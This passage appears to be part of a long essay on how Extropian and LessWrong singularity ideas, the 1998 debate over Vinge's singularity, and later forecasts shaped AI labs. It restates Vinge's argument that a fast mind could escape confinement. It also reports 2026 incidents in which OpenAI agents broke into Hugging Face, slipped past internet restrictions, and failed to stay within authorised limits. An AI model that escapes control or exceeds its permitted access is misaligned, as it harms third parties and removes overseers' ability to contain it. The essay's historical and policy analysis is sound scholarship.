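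In May 1998, More announced in *META* that he was splitting the Extropians list in two. Anyone could join the open list and debate anything, including "the basics". On the other, paying members would discuss ideas in depth and plan how to spread them, rather than argue over shared values. LessWrong used background reading for a similar purpose. Dai told his own subscribers that the site expected new members to know a good deal about human rationality before they posted, and especially before they got into disagreements. He directed them to Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences.

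Rules like these are sensible for a busy forum because they keep members from having the same beginner's argument every week. But they also made people who read the essays and found them unconvincing, or who gave up halfway, less likely to stay and object. After a few years of this, wide agreement on a forum is only weak evidence that an outsider would find the argument persuasive.

Members also admired people who followed an argument to a strange conclusion. More told McClellan that Extropian ideas required no new physics, and that "we follow chains of thinking" much further than most people will. He argued so calmly that McClellan found himself being drawn in. But each uncertain step in a chain adds doubt about the conclusion, as it does over the five steps of the larger claim, and a community that rewards reaching the conclusion has little reason to multiply the probabilities of the steps.

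The habit of taking odd ideas seriously had benefits too, because a group that dismissed them all would have missed decentralised payment systems. Deku-shrub, who recovered most of the magazine's back issues, found early articles on these systems among those on AI and brain enhancement. In 2009 Finney received the first bitcoin payment from one person to another.

In April 2010, a newcomer to the everything-list who called himself Skeletori raised an objection that was dropped without an answer. He argued that self-improvement is a search through an enormous space of possible designs. If the things people want a machine to do have no simple description, then simple rules probably won't find the improvements. Such searches tend to give diminishing returns, with long plateaus and occasional bursts of progress. Programs that evolve their own rules for evolving don't improve exponentially in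 practice, and he saw no reason why a more intelligent searcher would.

Jason Resch, another member, replied that intelligence consists of knowledge, memory and processing speed, and that faster processing produces more knowledge, some of which goes into building faster processors. His example was a program that designs chips and then runs on them. He then imagined that half of humanity had uploaded itself and was thinking a million times faster than the rest. After one day, the uploaded half would have lived through about 2,700 years, so intelligence would seem to have run away from the other half's point of view.

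Skeletori answered the next day that he agreed with everything Resch had said. He had taken the singularity to mean an intelligence explosion, and now understood it as a large acceleration in the pace of events, which is a weaker claim. But the uploading example doesn't address his objection. It involves a single jump in speed, after which progress would feel no faster to the uploaded people, as Finney had pointed out in 1996. The chip example does involve a feedback loop, but it runs away only if each faster chip saves more time than the next, harder search takes. Skeletori had asked about that, and nobody had answered him by the time he conceded.

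If more AI researchers had been on the lists, they might have pressed such points harder. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) suggests that there were so few because early disappointments had led researchers to stop trying to build a whole mind and work on separate functions such as vision and speech. The profession no longer discussed what would happen if it succeeded, which left outsiders to speculate about it.

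### Eighteen forecasts from one circle

This small circle influenced data that later writers treated as a record of expert opinion. Working for the Open Philanthropy Project, which makes large charitable grants, Muehlhauser (2016) examined 65 published forecasts of when AI would reach roughly human level. He knew the community well, having run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, until 2015.

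Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a relatively tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and met on the Extropians list and SL4, or were in regular contact with people who did. The remaining 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These groups account for 46 forecasts, which leaves 19 others. Muehlhauser gives that number as 29, probably by mistake.

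Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson. But he asked them all roughly the same questions within a short period, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as one survey. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, which MIRI had created, and contractors working with MIRI assembled the whole collection. Muehlhauser thought people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

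The 18 futurists' forecasts made up 28 percent of the collection, but they were not 18 independent pieces of evidence. If people read one another's estimates and rely on the same trend in computer power, a mistake about the trend will make all of them wrong in the same direction. The forecasts may still be right, but the agreement among them should count for less.

AI researchers published so few forecasts that, for a generation, anyone who wanted a date for human-level AI had little to consult except a few enthusiasts. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collection contains only three forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computer power until they reached an estimate of the human brain's power. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent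 expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005.

### From the lists to Oxford, DeepMind and the donors

Bostrom discovered the Extropians' discussions in 1996, while he was a graduate student in London. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, according to Khatchadourian, or in 1998, according to Lifeboat Foundation. The association was more academic and less libertarian than the Extropy Institute. He wrote his first paper on superintelligence mainly for other transhumanists. In it he argued that people would probably create superior artificial intellects whether or not anyone could guarantee they were harmless. This is close to step 3, that competition makes the process unstoppable.

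In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made millions in technology. Anders Sandberg, another former Extropian, joined him there. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Khatchadourian thought the book's contribution was to apply the methods of analytic philosophy to a disorderly body of existing ideas, and he didn't consider the book deeply original.

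Scientists took longer to persuade. Eric Horvitz, who became president of the main professional association for AI researchers in 2007, arranged a meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of AI. Most of the participants doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, and some suspected that transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency. Bart Selman, who helped to run the panel, remembered the attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen." But David McAllester, who headed the group on long-term questions, wasn't comfortable claiming 99 percent certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

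In January 2015, Tegmark hosted another meeting, in Puerto Rico. It ended with an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged ten million dollars for research on AI safety, and Bostrom's institute helped to judge the applications. The astronomer Martin Rees had also changed his mind. Burden recalls that Rees once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe. Rees later co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying threats to human survival, and by 2015 he was writing that nobody knew where the boundary with science fiction lay.

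The former Extropians were only partly responsible for this. Between the two meetings, neural networks with many layers had begun to recognise images and speech far better than earlier methods, and researchers were seeing progress they hadn't expected. The timing suggests that this new evidence mattered a great deal, in addition to the persuasive book, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for more than a decade.

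Donors and founders also connected these communities to AI companies. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave large sums to the Singularity Institute and backed the Summits. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, worked around 2000 for an AI company run by Ben Goertzel, a regular on SL4. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He and Hassabis met Thiel through that year's Summit, and Thiel's venture fund became one of the company's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, also gave money to the Singularity Institute and invested in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

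Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then spent years warning against building such systems. Altman was partly teasing a critic and may have been exaggerating, but DeepMind's early funding supports his claim about that company.

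These connections explain some of the laboratories' ambitions and early funding. The laboratories' neural network methods, however, came mainly from university and industrial research on which the mailing lists had little influence.

### Which steps survived

The laboratories' leaders still use the old vocabulary. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes Musk's February 2025 statement that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman traces today's fear of extinction to Vinge's 1983 essay, though Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959.

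Altman's sentence comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay in which he accepts steps 1 and 2 in a mild form. He calls researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but concedes that it isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. Klainerman considers the gap between the two enormous. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. Two later systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, can also change parts of the machinery they use to solve problems or learn. Klainerman thinks none of this comes close to general intelligence that keeps accelerating by itself.

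The two men largely agree about what the machines were doing but disagree about whether a loop that still needs people is an early stage of the runaway or something else. Altman rejected step 5 of the old story and wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country.

The most detailed evidence of opinion below the level of chief executives comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

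The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. They described the growth as exponential, meaning a growth exponent p of 1. Most participants expected AI to move gradually from helping with code to carrying out whole research projects. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

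However, participants in sixteen interviews doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Participants mentioned limited computing power in eleven interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Step 1 therefore had wide support in this group, but step 2, a speed-up with no limit near enough to matter, was disputed.

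Something like step 3 came up when participants discussed what governments or companies could do. They were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response when an AI system crosses them. One thought verifying that companies were complying would be "a nightmare". Another explained that holding a model back is expensive for a company that has to raise billions of dollars every year. But almost all favoured rules that would make the companies' work more visible, which people who thought the process was completely beyond control would have little reason to want.

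Step 4, the victory of the first machine, had much less support. In their abstract, Field and colleagues list power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but they counted it in only six interviews. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would worsen every other risk, and 17 worried that institutions would fail to keep up. One former laboratory researcher described a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first to succeed would gain permanent control of AI development, but these participants imagined the winner as a company, a nation or a group. The study reports no prediction that one machine would rule everything else, although the interviewers don't seem to have asked about this directly.

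Opinion differed sharply between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, discussed it regularly at work, and said their leaders encouraged this. Academics were more often sceptical. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers pointed to the progress they had seen from inside, which is real evidence. But participants also noted that strong believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. The difference may come partly from job applications selecting for believers, as the mailing lists' reading list once did.

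The sample has a similar weakness. The researchers found seven of the 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who never think about intelligence explosions had little chance of being invited and probably had less reason to accept. One person developed the categories alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers interested in the question reason about it, but they can't establish what share of all AI researchers agree.

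The warnings have reached politicians as well. Klainerman recalls that in 2023 hundreds of leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, which he finds paradoxical because he counts them among those pursuing the technology most aggressively. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, publicly accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and politicians began to talk about federal oversight. Calls for oversight make sense only if people can still influence the process, which is hard to reconcile with step 3, and the 2023 statement doesn't mention rule by a single machine.

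## Vernor Vinge's singularity and the 1998 debate over it

Step 3 of the larger claim, that nobody can stop the process, comes from Vernor Vinge. He is better known for claiming that nobody can foresee what comes after superhuman intelligence. In 1998 Robin Hanson organised a debate in which thirteen people commented on Vinge's ideas and Vinge replied. They argued mostly about prediction and speed, and Vinge conceded some points on prediction. They said little about competition, the argument most relevant to what companies and governments were doing in 2026.

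### A novelist's problem

"Hard" science fiction tries to work out in detail what technology could do. An author who wanted human characters on starships in the year 2500 had to explain why nobody had built anything smarter than people by then. If somebody had, the important characters would be superhuman, and a human author has no good way to write them.

Vinge raised this difficulty in an essay for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage that SF Dictionary reproduces, he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes a realistic interstellar future impossible to work out. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the essay as his first attempt at the subject in print. Ten years later, Vinge wrote that these writers could once set their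 fantasies millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to posthuman beings.

Two of Vinge's novels use different ways to get around the difficulty of writing about a future after the singularity. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* were in stasis during the singularity and return to an Earth with no people on it. *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into zones whose physical conditions limit how far minds and machines can develop. Vinge explained in 1998 that technical progress levels off after a few hundred years in stories set in the Slow Zone, so he could write about people there without having to account for superhuman ones.

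Yudkowsky pointed out during the debate that Vinge's early stories were about enhanced intelligence, including people who connected their brains to computers, and that superhuman minds that were purely AI appeared only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

Nobody can write a convincing character much cleverer than themselves. This is weak evidence about the future, because it would be just as true if no such being ever existed. But it helps explain why Vinge put so much weight on what people can't know, whereas Good had written mainly about how the machines would improve.

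### The 1993 paper

Vinge presented his fullest account in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and all but one, biological improvement of the brain, depended on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge used that trend to predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The range is wide, but the forecast can be proved wrong, and a little over four years of the range remain.

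Vinge expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than human brains.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would then be very fast. Natural selection tests a new design by letting real animals live or die with it. People can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. He thought a machine that ran such simulations even faster would be as big a change as the one from natural selection to human thought.

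Vinge listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until it caused lasting unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace more quickly. The singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

He also argued that people couldn't safely lock such a mind up and examine only its results, as the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes with limited access to data, by guards who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the guards' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within years of the prisoner's time. The argument requires only that the mind be faster than a human one, which Vinge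 called weak superhumanity. But it assumes that a human-level mind could find a way out, and his own example of the fast-thinking dog shows that extra time doesn't solve every problem.

### Enhancing people instead of building AI

Much of the 1993 paper is about amplifying human intelligence, which Vinge considered the easier approach because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

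Most of the projects Vinge suggested were modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a program. Artists could work with graphics software as partners, and programs that advised managers could also take guidance from them. Office networks could be designed to make a group more capable than its individual members. He also thought people vastly underestimated the internet as a tool combining humans and machines.

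Vinge also proposed linking computers to the nervous system. A link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but using it would require placing a huge number of electrodes precisely. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose developing brains might grow around the connection.

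Vinge had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he couldn't show it was. Enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", he warned, because humans had evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. His warning matters because people often propose enhancement as a way to keep humans in charge, and those humans would be the enhanced ones.

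### Signs that it would not happen

Vinge took the possibility of failure seriously. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, participants generally agreed that minds could run on nonbiological hardware, but they disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted an estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more than people believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than computers.

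Vinge expected that if that last group was right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work that further progress needed. Machines would be very powerful but would never "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age and also be the end of progress.

In 1998 Vinge described how the limits of software might prevent the singularity. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had obviously been impossible all along. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If increasing that power from a thousand units to a million doubled what software could do, the next doubling would require a trillion units. Vinge stressed that he wasn't claiming the law was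 true.

He suggested judging whether the singularity was coming by how programmers built large systems. If they went on specifying exactly what these systems should do, he would bet on Murphy's law. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems by comparing them to animals. From about 2012 the leading AI systems were neural networks, whose abilities come from training on data and often surprise the people who train them. This fits the second sign he described, although it shows only that one obstacle was smaller than he feared.

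Vinge was less certain of the outcome than his reputation suggests. On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities from most to least probable. A very fast takeoff spread across many small, connected systems came first. Second came no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. In 2007 he gave a talk entitled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

### How the debate worked

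In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point closely. To focus the discussion on one person's version, he invited 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's writings. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians list.

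The invitations to comment went well beyond the usual circle and included I. J. Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of these six commented. Most commenters were futurists or science-fiction writers, and several already belonged to the Extropian community, so the people who tested the idea were mainly those who found it interesting.

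Even so, the commenters were often critical. The science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick all responded. Benford thought that some resisting force would always keep progress from becoming infinite, and that most of humanity wouldn't take part. Brin placed Vinge in a long line of people who had hoped to transcend ordinary life, but still considered a singularity likely, partly because he found the alternatives too awful. Broderick wanted people to think hard about the idea rather than revere it. Peter McCluskey proposed changing the name to "the transcendence", since "singularity" encouraged people to imagine something infinite. Vinge agreed that this was probably the word's greatest weakness and said he had never meant to imply anything infinite.

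The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later included the debate as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

### Whether anything beyond the singularity can be foreseen

In 1995 Vinge had told *Wired* that things after the singularity were "completely unknowable", as quoted by Elon University. This is the Deep Blue argument that only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one would do. Humans would understand a superhuman mind about as well as a goldfish understands humans.

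The argument confuses predicting a mind's actions with predicting their outcome. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can be very confident that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, someone who knows a mind's goals and abilities may be able to predict the outcome without following any of its reasoning.

Hal Finney, the cryptographer who had criticised Yudkowsky's timetable in 1996, questioned the comparison between humans facing posthuman minds and lower animals facing humans. Insects have no understanding, he argued, so it is more useful to ask whether their instincts work when they meet humans. His example in the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is the butterfly, which avoids people as it avoids any large animal. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, this very simple model of humanity succeeds, and lice and cockroaches do even better.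 People might likewise predict a few things that matter to them about posthuman minds without understanding those minds.

Hanson rejected the comparison between humans and goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general language and a growing science of how minds work. He added that groups already understand things that no individual does. He thought the future was hidden by the usual "fog of possibilities", thicker than before, rather than by a wall. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, likened the difference between people and superhuman minds to that between computers with less and more memory. He thought a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything such a mind could do. The amount of time matters a lot, because an explanation that takes ten thousand years to follow is useless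 for forecasting.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. Few people could have been certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American election, but they could reasonably have thought it very likely. If nothing is predictable, people have no reason to consider any outcome likelier than another. Nielsen thought this ridiculous, because physics and mathematics rule some outcomes out. If relativity is right, no machine will signal faster than light. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists had also proved that no machine can solve certain problems efficiently.

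Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable. The first two could be true even if the third was false. Bostrom doubted the third claim and also thought it was damaging, because if people could learn nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another.

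Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its values would shape what it did there, and people could predict those values from its builders' values, unless the builders made a serious mistake. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. His forecast therefore depends on builders being able to give a machine the values they intend, which AI safety researchers now consider one of the hardest problems.

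Vinge conceded most of this. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still leaned intuitively toward the stronger claim, but found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He suggested that perhaps only a small part of a superhuman mind would be conscious, and that this part might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions using what an enormous unconscious system supplied, and to an observer it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point.

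In the version of the disagreement that survived, Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity was a horizon people would never reach, because their understanding would grow as they approached it. Vinge answered that this assumes the same people would still be there. A child contains everything that was in the embryo it grew from, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely moved to a new horizon. Minds that could copy, merge and divide themselves might have no lasting identity, so there might be no "us" whose understanding keeps up.

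The critics were right that complete unpredictability is untenable. Vinge's own paper contradicts it by describing what posthuman minds would be like and naming human extinction as a possibility. But the critics' confident predictions mostly came from physics. Nielsen admitted that he wasn't sure people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. Whether one intelligence ends up ruling the rest is that kind of question, so answering it requires an argument about power and motives rather than physical limits such as the speed of light.

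### How fast, and what follows from a fast mind

After Vinge conceded the point about prediction, Hanson argued that the real dispute was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become superhuman and hard to imagine within a billion years. Vinge suggested this was likely within a few decades, with the main transformation taking a few years or less. Hanson wanted an analysis to support that timing but found only the analogy with evolution.

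Hanson interpreted the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do, and he doubted this for two reasons. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had hardly changed in the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that other factors could explain the earlier growth, and that computers might have no visible effect until they passed some threshold. If their total power became millions of times greater than that of all human brains, and they used it as well as people do, problems might be solved proportionally faster. Hanson agreed that this was plausible, but calculated that it might give a doubling about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

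Max More raised a different objection. Human researchers already have human-level intelligence and haven't made themselves superhuman, so he asked why human-level machines should do so almost at once. Running the machines faster would help, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. They would also need money and the cooperation of companies and people who worked at their own speed. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still believed the change would be extremely fast, but said a slow one would be far safer and that he hoped for it.

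More's point about waiting is strongest for physical work such as building factories and testing drugs. It is weaker for software research, where an experiment may need only a computer. His comparison with human researchers also overlooks that engineers can copy and edit a program more easily than people can copy or edit their own brains.

Alexander Chislenko thought that futurists always fixed on whichever quantity was about to stop growing. They had extended the curves for population and then energy, and both had slowed. They then did the same for space travel, but switched to computer power before space travel had time to slow. As an example of such extrapolation, he had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also thought that a computer a million times more powerful might produce only "a lot of very fast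 insects" unless somebody also found better designs.

Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen that month, offered the most confident defence. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis should count too. He had earlier illustrated explosive growth by imagining AI researchers who halved the time each computer generation took. When Hanson examined the illustration, Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant it as a technical argument. His real reason for believing in the singularity was that he thought he could cause it. He believed that, with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

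Hanson had asked for analysis, and a teenager's confidence in his own abilities did not provide it. By 16 September Hanson had given up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and concluding that Vinge's concept amounted to the claim that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That seems a little hard on Vinge, who had tried to say what would count as evidence against him. But it is accurate about speed, the most dramatic part of his forecast, which Vinge supported only with an analogy and some strong intuitions.

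### Whether anyone argued for one ruling AI

None of the thirteen comments argues that a single machine would rule everything else, though two come close. Yudkowsky described how one self-improving program could set off the change in a fraction of a second, but he wrote about the resulting beings in the plural and left open whether separate agents would still exist. Bostrom suspected that there might not be many competing agents after the singularity. In the open discussion he called this the singleton thesis, the thesis that a permanent power without external rivals would form in the fairly near future. He added that this power could allow fierce competition within itself. In November Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton might contain many independent minds, including human ones.

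Among the members, den Otter came closest to wanting a single winner. He thought Extropians could command the future by becoming superintelligent first, and he wanted them to grow rich, set up a research centre, and gradually upload and enhance themselves. Yudkowsky rejected almost all of this. He wrote that the Extropians had no money or power and that enhancing human brains would take at least a decade. He also trusted humans even less than AIs. Above all, he didn't think the winner could command anything, because trying to control a superintelligence would probably end in disaster. His comment on Vinge opens with the warning that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", so he was not raising these objections to defend human interests.

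Others gave reasons to expect many powerful minds. Anders Sandberg listed what a technology would need to give its first owner power over everyone. It would have to be impossible to counter, even by simple means such as hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent rival projects, able to detect them, and willing to act even if desperate opponents struck back irrationally. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, and he thought superintelligence would not either, because competing groups and early prototypes would come before it. Chislenko hoped for a free market of minds and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg".

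Vinge did not imagine a ruler either. In an essay attached to his replies, he described a worldwide network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that joined together for large problems and split up for small ones. He compared them to bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the losers in a competition still contribute to later solutions. Sullivan suggested that such a thing already existed. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so the company that builds it is in a sense a superintelligence, made of people who communicate through language, money and law.

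Near the end, Mitchell Porter, who had also written a comment, joked that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and tossing a coin. One result was that Bostrom's singleton thesis was correct. The joke suggests that list members in 1998 knew about the idea but saw it as one possibility among several, and that it was not yet part of what "the singularity" meant.

### Whether competition makes it unstoppable

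In his comment, Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically certain. Vinge sympathized strongly with this view but distrusted his own reaction. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true. He added that such a combination is sometimes correct.

Yudkowsky argued that civilisation is unstable and must eventually end in extinction or a singularity, because those are the only two conditions that last. But this argument does not show how soon either must happen. An unstable arrangement can survive for centuries if people keep correcting it, and in that time they may find further options.

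Vinge made a better argument in 1993, that a ban only gives the advantage to somebody else. He applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine harmless would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous version.

Vinge's argument that a ban on AI development would fail is strong if only one country or company adopts the ban. It is weaker if everybody does, because anyone continuing the work would have to do it secretly. Vinge claimed that even a universal ban would fail, but he didn't explain who would continue the work or how they would hide. Training a leading AI system now takes very large data centres, which inspectors could find more easily than they could find a few programmers with good ideas. This objection would be much weaker if researchers learned to train such systems with much less computing power.

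A second weakness is that the argument assumes the winner benefits. Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If that is right, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and a rival that understood this would have no reason to race. The race continues only if the competitors think they can control the machine, or if they can't tell which step is the fatal one. The second case seems more troubling, because every improvement before the last may bring real profits and military power, and people can disagree in good faith about how near the last one is. In 1998 Vinge described two states, each convinced that the first superintelligence meant final victory, spying on each other and taking bigger and bigger chances in the final hours. He thought this could cause human extinction.

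One reply to Vinge is that states and companies have held technologies back before. Biologists suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference the next year. Many countries have banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned person. These cases show that restraint is possible, but neither technology offered much of an advantage to a country that ignored the limits. Biological weapons did offer one, and although the United States gave them up in 1969 and more than a hundred states later agreed to ban them, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest case for Vinge's argument, because their military value is obvious and yet only nine countries have them, partly because making the fissile material requires plants that are difficult to hide.

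Restraint by one company has worked less well. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built facial recognition software but had chosen to withhold it. A small start-up, Clearview AI, later sold a similar tool to police forces, almost exactly as Vinge had predicted.

Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This policy follows Vinge's reasoning, since a company without a clear lead expects someone else to do the work if it pauses.

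OpenAI then paused training more than once. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, after an agent had slipped past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September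 2026) that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

These decisions contradict the crude form of Vinge's claim, that fear makes no difference to a competitor. OpenAI accepted real delays while its rivals kept working. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI said it would end the September one when it was confident in additional safeguards. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a system it had not released, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

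On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step alone and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Someone who accepted Vinge's argument would expect this pattern, because evaluators put a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, while a slower pace puts it at a large one unless they slow down too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

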